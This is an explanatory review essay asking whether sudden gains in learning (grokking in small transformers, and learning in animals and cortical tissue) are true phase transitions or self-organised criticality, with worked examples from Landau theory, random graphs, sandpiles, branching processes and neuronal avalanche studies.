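# Phase Transitions and Criticality as Explanations for Sudden Gains in Function

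## What would make a sudden gain a phase transition?

A sudden gain in function is an abrupt and lasting improvement in what a system can do, after a period in which its measured performance hardly changed. Researchers have reported such gains in people, in animals under training and in artificial neural networks (computer programs that learn from examples). Physicists use the term phase transition for a change in the collective behaviour of a very large number of parts, such as the freezing of water or the loss of magnetisation in a heated magnet. The two can look alike on a graph, and many papers on learning borrow the physicists' term, but a steep curve alone does not meet the physical requirements for a phase transition. A narrower proposal, self-organised criticality, is that some systems drift towards a transition point without outside tuning.

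### An example and some terms

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and multiples of 97 count as zero. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 times 49 is 98, which counts as 1. The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 equations and was tested on the other half. Its accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the test half showed very little sign of rising before 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. Power and colleagues named this late success grokking.

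A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights; this one had about 400,000. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the program works out which way to change each weight to reduce the loss, then moves the weight slightly that way. The weights start at random values and the examples come in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs with different seeds are two trials of the same experiment. Power and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. For each new input, a transformer computes how much to draw on each earlier position in the text. Researchers call this mechanism attention and the resulting proportions an attention pattern.

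How sudden the gain looks depends on the axis. On a logarithmic scale of training steps, the test curve is flat for most of the plot and then rises steeply. On a linear scale, the flat part takes up about the first tenth of the run, and the climb takes up the rest. The length of the delay in this run is more remarkable than the speed of the rise. Anyone who calls a gain abrupt therefore has to name the axis, and should mean that the rise takes up a small part of the range plotted on it.

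The gain should also last, and it should recur when someone repeats the experiment under the same stated conditions. Power and colleagues ran each dataset size with three seeds, and used seven to measure learning time. The gain need not recur in every trial. If two animals in twenty show it, an explanation should account for that rate as well as the gain itself.

### Jumps over time, data and size

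Papers on learning plot performance against training time, amount of training data, and model size, which are different experiments. A curve over training time follows a single network. Each point on a curve over data is a separate network trained on a different amount of data, so the curve can jump even if no network changed abruptly during training. A curve over model size compares networks that differ in their construction, and often in their data and training time too. In work on language models, an emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so it appears as a jump on a curve over model size.

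A smooth effect can look like a jump when it is measured differently. Power and colleagues also trained networks on a table for combining permutations of five objects. With 25 to 30 percent of the table as training data, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. Compounded over five points, that makes learning five to eight times slower. The increase is steep but shows no sign of a break. Yet if an experimenter stops every run at 100,000 steps, networks will succeed above some amount of data and fail below it, and that threshold will be partly due to the stopping rule. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) therefore defines an ability in terms of the sequence of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule. Changing any of these may change the shape of the curve.

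### The two kinds of transition

A phase transition needs a control parameter, the quantity someone varies, and an order parameter, a measured quantity that indicates which phase the system is in. For a magnet, the control parameter can be the temperature or an applied magnetic field, and the order parameter is the magnetisation, the degree to which the atomic spins line up.

Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, uses a magnet with one preferred axis to show both kinds of transition in one material. At a low temperature, if the field is swept from pointing down to pointing up, the magnetisation flips at full strength as the field passes through zero. This is a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps. If the magnet is instead heated with no field, the magnetisation shrinks steadily, reaches zero at a definite temperature and stays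 at zero above it. This is a continuous transition (second-order in older texts), in which the order parameter changes without a jump but its rate of change or its fluctuations become singular, meaning infinite or discontinuous at a point. The temperature at which this happens is a critical point.

At a critical point, fluctuations appear at every scale, from neighbouring atoms up to the whole sample. As a result, many details of the material stop mattering, which is called universality. *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns* (Hohenberg and Krekhov, 2014) lists the standard cases. A fluid at the critical point between liquid and gas follows the same power laws, with the same exponents, as a magnet with one preferred axis, although the two are otherwise very different. The number of spatial dimensions and the number of components in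 the order parameter determine the exponents. If learning systems had critical points of this kind, a very simple model might predict the exponents of a complicated network. There is no basis for expecting this if the change is first-order or is not a transition at all.

### One function that gives both

Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions shows where the two kinds come from. It starts from the free energy, the quantity that a system at a fixed temperature settles down to minimise, and writes it as a short polynomial in the order parameter m:

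F(m) = a·m² + b·m⁴ + f·m⁶

Here f is positive, and a is proportional to how far the temperature is above a reference value, so lowering the temperature lowers a. The function is smooth throughout, and any abrupt change comes from the movement of its lowest point.

Take b = 2 and f = 1. While a is positive, F has a single valley at m = 0, the disordered state. When a turns negative the bottom of that valley becomes a hump and two new valleys open on either side of it. At a = −0.01 they lie at m = ±0.05, and at a = −0.04 at about ±0.1. The order parameter grows as the square root of the distance past the transition, so it starts from zero without a jump, but with an infinite slope. (Landau's square root is only approximate for real three-dimensional materials, whose measured exponents differ.)

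Just before the transition, the valley at zero becomes very flat. A weak push h displaces the system by h/(2a), which is 12.5 times h at a = 0.04 and 50 times h at a = 0.01. The system also recovers more slowly. If it slides downhill at a speed proportional to the slope, a small disturbance dies away over a time proportional to 1/a. Physicists call this critical slowing down, and it may warn of a transition before it happens.

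Changing b to −2 while leaving f at 1 gives one of Hohenberg and Krekhov's two first-order forms; the other adds a cubic term. As a falls below 4/3, two side valleys appear while the valley at zero remains. At a = 1 all three valleys, at m = 0 and m = ±1, are equally deep, with barriers between them. Below a = 1 the side valleys are deeper, so the favoured value of m jumps in size from 0 to 1 without taking any value in between.

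The system may not jump there. A barrier holds it at m = 0 until a falls to zero, unless a disturbance is large enough to carry it across. Until then it is metastable, meaning that it persists although a more favourable state exists. If a is lowered slowly and nothing disturbs the system, m jumps from 0 to about 1.15 at a = 0. If a is then raised again, m stays in the side valley until a = 4/3, where it drops from about 0.82 to 0. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. *Real Space Investigation of order-disorder transition of vortex lattice in Co-intercalated 2H-NbSe2* (2016), a study of magnetic vortices in a superconductor, lists superheating and supercooling, the two arms of a hysteresis loop, among the distinctive features of first-order transitions.

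Metastability can produce a sudden change over time while the control parameter stays fixed. Water cooled below its freezing point, for example, can remain liquid for a long time and then freeze all at once, even though the surrounding temperature hasn't changed. When a network trained at fixed settings plateaus and then suddenly improves, the same kind of transition could be responsible. Showing this would require identifying the setting that corresponds to temperature and the barrier that kept the network on the plateau.

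The function also shows why slowing down is an unreliable warning of a first-order jump. At a = 1, where the valleys are equally deep, the valley at zero is still strongly curved, so small disturbances die away quickly. Recovery slows only near a = 0, at the end of the metastable range, and a large enough disturbance may have pushed the system into the other valley long before then.

Hysteresis can count as evidence against a theory as well as for one. Without a magnetic field, the standard superconducting transition is continuous and should show no hysteresis loop. *Intrinsic hysteresis in the presumed superconducting transition of hydrides under high pressure* (2021) discusses materials that did show a loop, and gives a first-order transition as the first explanation to consider. A loop can also appear because the control parameter was swept too fast for the system to keep up. Experimenters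 can test for this by repeating the sweep more slowly and checking whether the loop remains.

Mathematicians call this change in the valleys a bifurcation, meaning a change in the number or stability of a dynamical system's steady states as a parameter varies. In the example, bifurcations occur at a = 0 and at a = 4/3. A bifurcation requires less than a phase transition does, since a single equation in one variable can bifurcate without a large population of parts or any collective behaviour. Hohenberg and Krekhov treat instabilities in driven systems, such as a fluid heated from below, with nearly the same equations as phase transitions, and call the resemblance "formal, rather than physical". A model of learning that reduces a network to one or two variables may therefore explain a jump but leave open whether the network undergoes a phase transition.

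### A transition made only of links

A phase transition doesn't require temperature or energy. One also occurs in a large network whose nodes are linked in pairs at random, with an average of c links per node. When c is small, the nodes form small separate clusters, but when c is large, one giant component contains a fixed share S of all the nodes, however many there are. The control parameter is c and the order parameter is S.

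A short argument gives S. A node lies outside the giant component exactly when none of its neighbours belongs to it. Each neighbour belongs with probability S, so the number of such neighbours averages cS. In a large random graph that number follows the Poisson distribution, for which the probability of getting none is exp(−cS). The share of nodes outside is 1 − S, and therefore

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

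S = 0 always solves the equation, and for c up to 1 it is the only solution, so there is no giant component at c = 0.9. Above 1 there is a second solution, with S about 0.18 at c = 1.1, 0.58 at 1.5, and 0.80 at 2. Increasing the average from 0.9 to 1.5 links per node joins scattered fragments into a component with more than half the nodes, though no single added link differs in kind from the others.

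The transition is continuous. S rises from zero at c = 1, where its slope jumps from 0 to 2. Clusters grow before the giant component appears. The cluster around a randomly chosen node has an average size of 1/(1 − c), which is 10 nodes at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. Someone who recorded only the giant component would miss this sign of the approaching transition.

### Why size is the test

Strictly, a finite system cannot have a sharp transition. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, gives the argument for the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down. Its free energy is calculated from the logarithm of a sum with one positive term for every arrangement of the spins, and each term varies smoothly with temperature. A finite grid has finitely many arrangements, so the sum and its logarithm are also smooth, and the free energy cannot have a break at any temperature. Kadanoff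 calls the general statement, that a sharp transition requires some infinity in the system, the "extended singularity theorem". Physicists were slow to accept this. At a meeting in 1937, they could not agree whether the standard sum could account for a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put it to a vote.

Landau's function seems to be an exception to the theorem because it puts the system exactly at the lowest point, where only an infinite system would stay. A finite system fluctuates, taking the value m with probability proportional to exp(−V·F(m)/T), where V is its volume and T its temperature in units of energy. In the first-order example, the odds of finding it in one of the side valleys rather than at zero are roughly exp(V(1 − a)/T). If V/T is 10, the odds go from about 3 to 1 against to 3 to 1 in favour as a falls from 1.1 to 0.9. If V/T is 1,000, the same change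 happens as a falls from 1.001 to 0.999. The average of m follows a smooth curve in both cases, but the steep part narrows in proportion to 1/V. *Phase transitions in quantum chromodynamics* gives the same rule for first-order transitions in general, and adds that the apparent transition point shifts by a similar amount.

The transition in the random graph sharpens more slowly as the graph grows. For N nodes, the blurred region around c = 1 has a width of order N^(−1/3), or about 0.1 for a thousand nodes and 0.01 for a million.

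Finite-size scaling tests for a phase transition by checking whether the change becomes sharper and the fluctuations grow as the system gets larger. In a crossover, the change is steep but stays smooth however large the system becomes. A single curve from one system is not enough to distinguish the two.

Particle physics provides an instructive case. At around two trillion degrees, the particles that make up ordinary nuclei break up into quarks and gluons, and for years physicists did not know whether the early universe had gone through a true transition as it cooled. Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2008), in *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model*, simulated the change in boxes of different sizes and measured the susceptibility, a quantity that peaks where fluctuations are strongest. The height of the peak grows in proportion to the volume at a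 first-order transition and as some other power of the volume at a continuous one, while at a crossover it stops growing. The largest box had eight times the volume of the smallest, so a first-order transition would have made the peak eight times higher, but it did not grow. The researchers also extrapolated the inverse of the peak height to infinite volume, where a true transition would give zero, and got 22 with an uncertainty of 2. They concluded that the change, though rapid, was a crossover.

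The method does detect transitions where they exist. For a simplified theory with gluons and no quarks, *Lattice QCD* (2014) shows the peak growing in proportion to the volume. A finding of a crossover is less secure. *Symmetry, Confinement and the phase diagram of QCD* (2009) argues that no calculation at finite volume and finite resolution can establish one, because a weak first-order transition may produce visible growth only in volumes larger than anyone has simulated. A peak that has stopped growing is therefore good evidence of a crossover over the sizes tested, but not proof at larger sizes.

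### Tests for a claimed transition

Much of the literature on learning falls well short of this standard. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) criticises studies of grokking for typically inferring a phase transition from isolated observables. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) is a recent example of the looser usage, though it studies ordinary language training. Hong and Hong trained a network of 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare's text and tracked the length and variety of the words it produced. Several of these measures shifted together early in training, as letter fragments gave way to words, and the shift was visible on a linear time axis. This is decent evidence of a reorganisation, but curves from a network of one size cannot show that the shift would sharpen in a larger one, so "transition" only describes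 the change.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard, and its design shows what evidence for a transition in a brain, an animal or a network should include.

- A stated control parameter, which the experimenter can set and hold fixed while the system settles. Bi and colleagues vary the fraction of an addition table that the network trains on. Training time is a poor candidate, because nobody can hold it still.
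- An order parameter, preferably something other than the score in need of explanation. Zhao's reason is that a score which counts answers only as right or wrong can jump while the quantity underneath it rises smoothly. Bi and colleagues measure how far the network's internal activity concentrates in a few directions.
- Sharpening with size. This requires deciding what size means, which is harder for a network than for a box of gas. Bi and colleagues keep the network fixed and enlarge the task, doing addition modulo primes from 53 to 397. They avoid adding weights or layers, on the ground that this would change the kind of system. The choice is defensible but open to dispute, since a big enough task would eventually run into the limits of a fixed network, and their sizes span less than a factor of ten.
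- Growing fluctuations. The spread of the order parameter, across repeated runs or over time, should peak near the transition, and the peak should keep rising as the system grows. Bi and colleagues compare a peak that rises as a power of size with one that levels off. That rules out only the simplest sort of crossover, but it is a comparison the claim could have lost.
- Coexistence or hysteresis, where someone claims a first-order transition. Near the transition point, repeated trials should fall into two groups with few cases between them, and the gap should empty further as the system grows; or else the change should happen at different settings on the way up and on the way down. Two groups at a single size are not enough, because chance differences between runs can produce them as well. At their two largest primes Bi and colleagues found only one group, although another of their statistics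 leaned towards a first-order jump, and they left the order of the transition undecided.

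## What is self-organised criticality, and what does it predict?

A magnet reaches its critical point only if somebody sets its temperature precisely, and nobody tunes a brain in this way. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some slowly driven systems reach a critical point without such tuning, which they called self-organised criticality. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) describes the three physicists' aim as finding a common origin for fractals, which look alike at every magnification, and for a type of noise dominated by slow fluctuations. They were not trying to explain learning.

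### The sandpile

The best-known model is a simulated pile of sand on a square grid, where each site holds some number of grains.

1. Add one grain to a site chosen at random.
2. If any site holds four or more grains, it topples: it loses four grains, and each of its four neighbours gains one.
3. A site at the edge has fewer than four neighbours, so when it topples some of its grains fall off the grid.
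4. Repeat the toppling until every site holds three grains or fewer. Only then add the next grain.

An avalanche is all the topplings that follow one added grain. On a three-by-three grid with three grains on each site, adding one more grain to the centre makes every site topple, the centre twice, and 12 of the 28 grains fall off. This leaves three grains at the middle of each side, one at each corner and none in the centre, so another grain added to the centre causes no toppling.

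While the pile is quiet, each new grain raises the density, which is the average number of grains per site. During an avalanche, grains can fall off the edge, which lowers the density. Avalanches in a sparse pile are small and seldom reach the edge, so the pile fills up until avalanches grow large enough to carry many grains away, as they do in an overfull pile. The timing in step 4 matters because if grains arrived faster than avalanches could finish, the pile would always be active and there would be no separate cascades to count. Watkins and colleagues note that physicists have argued about whether such slow driving is itself a form of tuning.

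The claim that the pile settles at a critical point needs a separate argument, and *Driving Sandpiles to Criticality and Beyond* (Fey, Levine and Wilson, 2009) examines the standard one. If the pile's edges are closed and no grains are added, its density stays fixed and can be treated as a control parameter. Toppling dies out below a threshold density and continues forever above it. The argument is that an open pile gains grains when it is quiet and loses them when it is active, so its density should settle at exactly that threshold.

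The open sandpile settles at a density very close to the closed grid's threshold, but not equal to it. In simulations by Fey and colleagues, the threshold was 2.125288 grains per site, while the open pile settles at 2.125. They also proved that the two values differ on a ring of sites with doubled links, where the threshold is about 2.4966 and the open pile settles at 2.5. On this ring, the open pile passes the threshold and keeps changing slowly.

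Hoffman, Johnson and Meisel (2026), in *Activated random walk exhibits self-organized criticality*, attribute this to the sandpile's long-lasting dependence on its starting arrangement, and prove that a different model behaves as the theory predicts. In activated random walk, particles move randomly along a line, fall asleep when alone, wake when another particle arrives, and drop off at the ends. As the line gets longer, its settled density approaches the threshold of the closed version, and its state stops depending on the starting arrangement as soon as it holds enough particles. The proof covers only one dimension, but it is the first of its kind for any mathematical model, 39 years after the original proposal.

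### How large the avalanches are

A branching process describes how a cascade grows without modelling a grid. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) explains it with an early earthquake model, recast as a tree of dominoes. Each domino has two more behind it, and when it falls it knocks over each of them with probability p. The branching parameter s, the average number of dominoes that each falling domino knocks over, is therefore 2p.

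If one domino falls at the start, the next generation has s falls on average, the one after that s², and so on. When s is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

This comes to 10 dominoes at s = 0.9 and 100 at s = 0.99. The same sum gave the average cluster size in the random graph. At s = 1 every cascade still dies out, but the average size is infinite. Above s = 1, some cascades never stop.

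The average hides how unequal cascades are. When n dominoes have fallen, 2n stood behind them, of which n − 1 fell and n + 1 stayed up. The probability of a cascade of exactly n is therefore

P(n) = C(n) · p^(n−1) · (1 − p)^(n+1)

where C(n) counts the possible shapes of the cascade (1, 2, 5, 14 and so on). For large n and s near 1 this becomes

P(n) ≈ 0.56 · n^(−3/2) · exp(−n(1 − s)²)

The middle factor is a power law, which has no typical size. The last factor cuts it off at around 1/(1 − s)² dominoes, which is 100 at s = 0.9 and 10,000 at s = 0.99. At s = 1 there is no cutoff. A quarter of cascades stop at the first domino, about one in nine reaches 100 dominoes, and about one in ninety reaches 10,000.

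The size of a self-organised system limits the size of its avalanches, so their distribution has a cutoff too. The probability of an avalanche of size n is expected to follow P(n) ∝ n^(−τ), where τ is the size exponent, up to a largest size that grows as a power of the system's width. Finite-size scaling is therefore a useful test. The power law extends further as a critical system grows, whereas adding dominoes to a tree held at s = 0.99 leaves the cutoff at about 10,000.

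For activated random walk, Hoffman and colleagues have a short argument that large avalanches must be fairly common. If k particles are added one after another at the centre of a settled line, they cannot all come to rest within a distance of k/2, because each site can hold only one sleeping particle. At least one of the k avalanches must therefore reach that far. All k avalanches have the same probability distribution, so each has at least a 1/k chance of doing so. With k = 100, each avalanche has at least a 1% chance of covering 50 sites or more.

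The original sandpile model is a poor example of the scaling that self-organised criticality predicts. According to Watkins and colleagues, nobody has fully established how its avalanches scale, whereas the Manna model, a variant in which grains move to randomly chosen neighbours, scales cleanly. Experiments on real sand failed to find robust scaling. Experiments on rice gave better evidence, though Creutz reports in *Self-organized criticality* that only long-grain rice looked critical and that short-grain rice gave ambiguous results.

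### Networks that rewire themselves

Connections in a brain change over time, unlike the fixed neighbours in a sandpile. In *Topological Evolution of Dynamical Networks*, Bornholdt and Rohlf (2000) simulated a network whose links respond to its activity. Each node is either +1 or −1. At each time step, it adds up the signals on its incoming links, some of which reverse the signal's sign, and takes the sign of the total. Nearly all nodes freeze at one value when there are few links per node, but most keep flipping when there are many. In a very large network, the transition occurs at an average of two incoming links per node.

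Bornholdt and Rohlf let a network run until its activity repeated itself, then picked a node at random. The node gained a link from another random node if its state had stayed constant, and lost a link if it had flipped. After many rounds, networks of 1,024 nodes settled at about 2.55 links per node, whether they had started with 1.5 or 3. The excess over 2 shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of nodes, and their fitted formula gives 2.02 for a million nodes.

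*Modeling complex systems with adaptive networks* (2013) explains that the rule works because a node's activity carries information about the whole network. The share of frozen nodes drops steeply near two links per node, so whether one node is frozen is a fair guide to which side of the threshold the network is on. As in the sandpile, the adjustment is slow and the activity is fast.

Some self-adjusting networks hover around the critical point instead of settling at it. *Correlations Induced by Depressing Synapses in Critically Self-Organized Networks with Quenched Dynamics* (2016) describes this behaviour, which physicists call quasi-criticality, in a model where the connections between neurons weaken with use and then recover. The fluctuations around the critical point would persist even in an infinite network.

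### Learning from mistakes

In *Learning from mistakes*, Chialvo and Bak proposed that a learning system could benefit from being near a critical point, where a small push has a large effect. A network there should need only small changes to adapt. Their model has an input layer, a middle layer and an output layer, and a signal always follows the strongest connection. Connections change only when the output is wrong. The model then slightly weakens the two connections that carried the signal and adds the lost strength to other connections into the same neurons.

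The network had seven inputs, seven outputs and 300 neurons between them, and it learned to pair each input with its assigned output in a few hundred steps. When Chialvo and Bak changed the pairing, the network adapted quickly, and when they restored the first pairing, the network relearned it much faster than before. Learning stops at the first success, so the connections in use end up barely stronger than the alternatives, and weakening them slightly is enough to redirect a signal.

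Chialvo and Bak called this state "probably critical", but they reported no distribution of avalanche sizes. In a later paper, *Adaptive learning by extremal dynamics and negative feedback*, they granted that the model perhaps doesn't generally reach a strict critical state with power-law avalanches. The near-ties between connections are enough to explain the fast relearning, so the model is a good argument for keeping connections closely balanced but a much weaker one for criticality.

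### A passing cascade and a lasting gain

The main difficulty in using this theory to explain a sudden gain in function is that an avalanche leaves no lasting improvement. In a settled sandpile, it only replaces one typical arrangement of grains with another. *Stationary activated random walk* (Johnson, Junge and Meisel, 2026) proves a strong form of this for activated random walk. If a settled line is long enough, adding particles equal to some small fixed fraction of its length, at the centre or at random places, erases practically all trace of the earlier arrangement. If performance depended on avalanches alone, it would rise during a large one and then fall back.

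The model does undergo one lasting change, but earlier, while the system is filling up. In a simulation of 2,000 sites by Hoffman and colleagues, the density rose steadily as particles arrived and then levelled off at about 0.889. A new particle disturbs only its surroundings until the density levels off, after which it can set off activity along the whole line. If some function needed signals to cross the entire system, it could appear at this point and stay. But that would be an ordinary continuous transition with density as the control parameter, and the large avalanches would accompany the gain rather than cause it.

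A cascade can cause a lasting gain only if it changes something that outlasts it, such as the strength or layout of connections. The new arrangement must also survive later cascades, and some feedback must favour arrangements that perform better. Bornholdt and Rohlf's network undergoes lasting changes, but it has no task on which it could improve.

Several researchers have proposed parts of what is missing. In *Self-Organization of Complex Systems*, Paczuski and Bak borrowed the idea of punctuated equilibrium from palaeontology, in which long quiet periods preserve a system's past and bursts allow the system to change. In their account of evolution, an avalanche of extinctions leaves a different set of species behind, so the avalanche itself changes the system. But nothing in this account makes the new set better at any particular task.

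Bak and Chialvo's model includes this feedback. They compare it to a pile of sand in which grains run from an input at the top to exits at the bottom. If a grain leaves by the wrong exit, more sand is added to the path it took, which tends to block that path next time. If it leaves by the right one, the pile stays as it is. Over time, the shape of the pile becomes a record of past mistakes. *Self-organized criticality in neural network models* (2012) describes a 2010 model by Lucilla de Arcangelis and Hans Herrmann that produces critical avalanches and learns logical rules by adapting its connections. The model's success and learning time both depended strongly on how fast the connections adapted.

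These models make it plausible that a network can have critical cascades and lasting memory at the same time. None of them links a jump in performance to a single large cascade. Researchers would have to record cascades and performance in the same system to establish that link, and show that the gain follows a large cascade, persists after it, and does not appear when they keep the connections from changing.

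### Power laws without criticality

Most claims of self-organised criticality, including those about cascades of firing in brain tissue, begin with a power law in the sizes of events. This is weak evidence, because much simpler processes also produce power laws. For example, if a number starts at 1 and doubles each time a coin lands heads, stopping at the first tail, its chance of reaching 1,024 is 1 in 1,024. In general, its chance of reaching a large size is inversely proportional to that size. This process produces an exact power law without interacting parts or a critical point.

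Pooling data can have the same effect. Suppose the branching parameter of the domino tree drifts evenly from 0 to 1 while someone records cascades. Averaging the formula for P(n) over that range gives a power law with exponent 2 and no cutoff, although every cascade came from a tree below its critical point. Watkins and colleagues list a similar sweep among the rival explanations. They also note that some sandpile models in which grains move in only one direction have power-law avalanches but no correlations between different places.

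It is also easy to see a power law where there isn't one, or to measure it badly. The traditional method is to plot a histogram with both axes logarithmic and fit a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tried this on 10,000 artificial whole numbers drawn from a power law with exponent 2.5, and got 1.5. The method of maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the data most probable, gave 2.49. For continuous data its formula is

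α = 1 + N / Σ ln(x/x_min)

where α is the exponent, x_min is the size above which the power law holds, and the sum runs over the N observations above it.

Clauset and colleagues recommend first estimating the lower cutoff x_min and the exponent α, then calculating the probability that data drawn from a true power law would fit at least as badly as the observed data. They reject the power law if this probability is 0.1 or less. Finally, they recommend comparing the power law with other heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, which can look nearly straight on log-log axes over a limited range. Of 24 data sets that others had described as power laws, some passed these tests and some did not.

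Careful analysts can still get different fits for the same phenomenon. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) compares this work with an earlier survey by Newman alone. Eleven phenomena appear in both, and the fits differ because the two studies used different fitting ranges and applied maximum likelihood differently.

Defenders of the theory reply that the case should not rest on one exponent. Watkins and colleagues call self-organised criticality "easy to test for badly and difficult to test for well". They ask for scaling that depends on system size in the expected way, correlations across space and time, and signs that the system tunes itself. Theory also relates different exponents to each other. Johnson and colleagues conjecture that in activated random walk a single exponent governs density fluctuations, avalanche areas and the time it takes for the state of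 the line to stop depending on its initial arrangement.

A more widely used relation connects the size of an avalanche with how long it lasts. Suppose sizes follow a power law with exponent τ, durations follow one with exponent α, and an avalanche of duration T typically has a size proportional to T^γ. The chance of exceeding duration T must then match the chance of exceeding the corresponding size, which requires

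γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1)

For the domino tree at s = 1, τ is 3/2, α is 2 and γ is 2, so the relation holds. The coin game fails the test because the number of tosses follows an exponential law, not a power law.

The relation is a weaker test of criticality than it looks, because its derivation does not assume a critical point. Any process whose event sizes and durations both follow power laws, and are closely enough linked, will satisfy it. Agreement is stronger evidence when theory has fixed the exponents in advance, and when the cutoff moves to larger events as the system grows.

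## Do brains operate near a critical point?

According to the critical brain hypothesis, networks of neurons work at or close to the point where activity on average neither dies out nor grows, and they process information best there. Physicists proposed versions of this idea in the 1990s, including Chialvo and Bak's model, but had no recordings from real neurons to support them. John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz published the first supporting recordings in 2003.

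### Avalanches in slices of rat cortex

Beggs and Plenz grew slices of rat cortex for about four weeks on a grid of 60 electrodes spaced 0.2 millimetres apart. They recorded seven of these cultures for 70 hours in total, without stimulating them. Each electrode measured the local field potential, the combined voltage of many cells around it. A sharp negative peak in this voltage indicates that a group of nearby neurons fired together.

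They divided time into bins a few milliseconds long. An avalanche was a run of consecutive bins that each had at least one active electrode, with an empty bin before and after. Its size was either the number of electrodes activated or their summed voltage, and its duration was the number of bins.

Avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, up to about 60 electrodes. The distribution of durations had an exponent close to 2 at first, then fell off more steeply. Both exponents match those of the domino tree at its critical point. Beggs and Plenz estimated the branching parameter directly by comparing the number of active electrodes in the first two bins of each avalanche. For avalanches that began at a single electrode, they got 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19. When they shifted the time of every event at random by up to 4 milliseconds, the estimate fell to 0.7, so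 the result depended on fine timing.

The size exponent depends on the width of the bins, because wide bins merge separate avalanches and narrow bins split single ones. Beggs and Plenz set the width for each culture to the average time between successive events anywhere on the grid, about 4 milliseconds. The estimated branching parameter passed through 1 at nearly the same width, which makes the choice less arbitrary.

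They also analysed half of the grid, then a quarter, and the power law's cutoff fell to the number of electrodes remaining. Using fewer electrodes shrinks the window of observation but not the tissue, so the result only resembles finite-size scaling. A network slightly below its critical point could pass the same test. In the domino tree, for example, the cutoff at a branching parameter of 0.98 is about 2,500 events, far too large to detect with 60 electrodes.

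Later analysts disagreed about whether the power laws were real. *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* (2011) applied likelihood tests to recordings from rats and monkeys and found that a power law fitted better than exponential, log-normal and gamma distributions. *Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble Recordings in Cat, Monkey, and Human Cerebral Cortex* (2012) found that avalanches built from the firing of up to 160 individual neurons never clearly followed a power law. Avalanches built from negative voltage peaks seemed to follow one, but so did avalanches built from positive peaks, which are less directly related to firing. Stricter statistical tests did not support these apparent power laws.

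### Why a critical network should respond to the widest range of inputs

Even if the statistics are right, they do not explain why a brain should be critical. One possible reason is that criticality helps it sense a wide range of intensities. Light, sound and smells vary in intensity by many orders of magnitude, but a single neuron distinguishes only a narrow range. *Optimal Dynamical Range of Excitable Networks at Criticality* (Kinouchi and Copelli, 2006) proposed that a network of such neurons covers the widest range when its branching parameter equals one.

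Their model has 100,000 elements, each linked to about ten others at random. A resting element fires if an outside signal arrives or if a firing neighbour sets it off, and then needs a few time steps to recover. The strength of the stimulus, r, is the rate at which outside signals reach each element. The response, F, is the average share of elements that are firing. If recovery takes three steps, F approximately satisfies

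F = (1 − 4F) · [1 − (1 − sF/10)^10 · exp(−r)]

where s is the branching parameter. The first factor is the share of elements at rest, and the bracket is the chance that something sets a resting element off.

Dynamic range is the ratio between the stimulus that produces 90% of the possible rise in response and the stimulus that produces 10% of it. In decibels it is ten times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, so 10 dB means a tenfold range and 20 dB a hundredfold range. Solving the equation for several values of s gives:

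| Branching parameter s | Stimulus for 10% of the rise | Stimulus for 90% of the rise | Ratio | Dynamic range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no links) | 0.0220 | 1.03 | 47 | 16.7 dB |
| 0.9 | 0.0040 | 0.87 | 219 | 23.4 dB |
| 0.98 | 0.0024 | 0.85 | 361 | 25.6 dB |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.85 | 433 | 26.4 dB |
| 1.2 | 0.0062 | 0.96 | 155 | 21.9 dB |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the response to weak stimuli. Below the critical point, links amplify a weak signal because each firing sets off a small cascade, but the response still shrinks in proportion to the stimulus. At the critical point, the response shrinks only as the square root of the stimulus, so a stimulus 100 times weaker gives a response 10 times weaker. Above the critical point, the network fires without any stimulus, and this background activity masks weak signals.

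Kinouchi and Copelli also suggested how a network could find the critical point. Activity without input is a sign that s is above one, so the network could weaken its links when this happens.

### Shifting excitation and inhibition with drugs

Shew, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Neuronal Avalanches Imply Maximum Dynamic Range in Cortical Networks at Criticality*, tested the prediction on 16 cultures of rat cortex. They recorded an hour of spontaneous activity from each culture, then gave it brief electric shocks of different strengths through one electrode. They repeated each strength 40 times and measured the response over the half second after each shock. They repeated the procedure with drugs in the culture medium, using picrotoxin to weaken inhibition (the signals by which neurons keep each other from firing) and AP5, alone or with DNQX, to weaken excitation.

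The measure κ estimates how far a neuronal culture is from the critical point by comparing its avalanche sizes with a power law of exponent 1.5. It equals 1 plus the average gap between the two cumulative distributions at ten avalanche sizes. In network simulations, κ was nearly equal to the branching parameter.

Without drugs, κ averaged 1.14 and the dynamic range 5.0 dB. Weakening excitation with drugs lowered κ to 0.81 and the range to 3.4 dB. Weakening inhibition raised κ to 1.51 but also lowered the range, to 2.4 dB. These ranges, equivalent to ratios of about 3.2, 2.2 and 1.7, are well below the simulated values. Shew and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the recordings.

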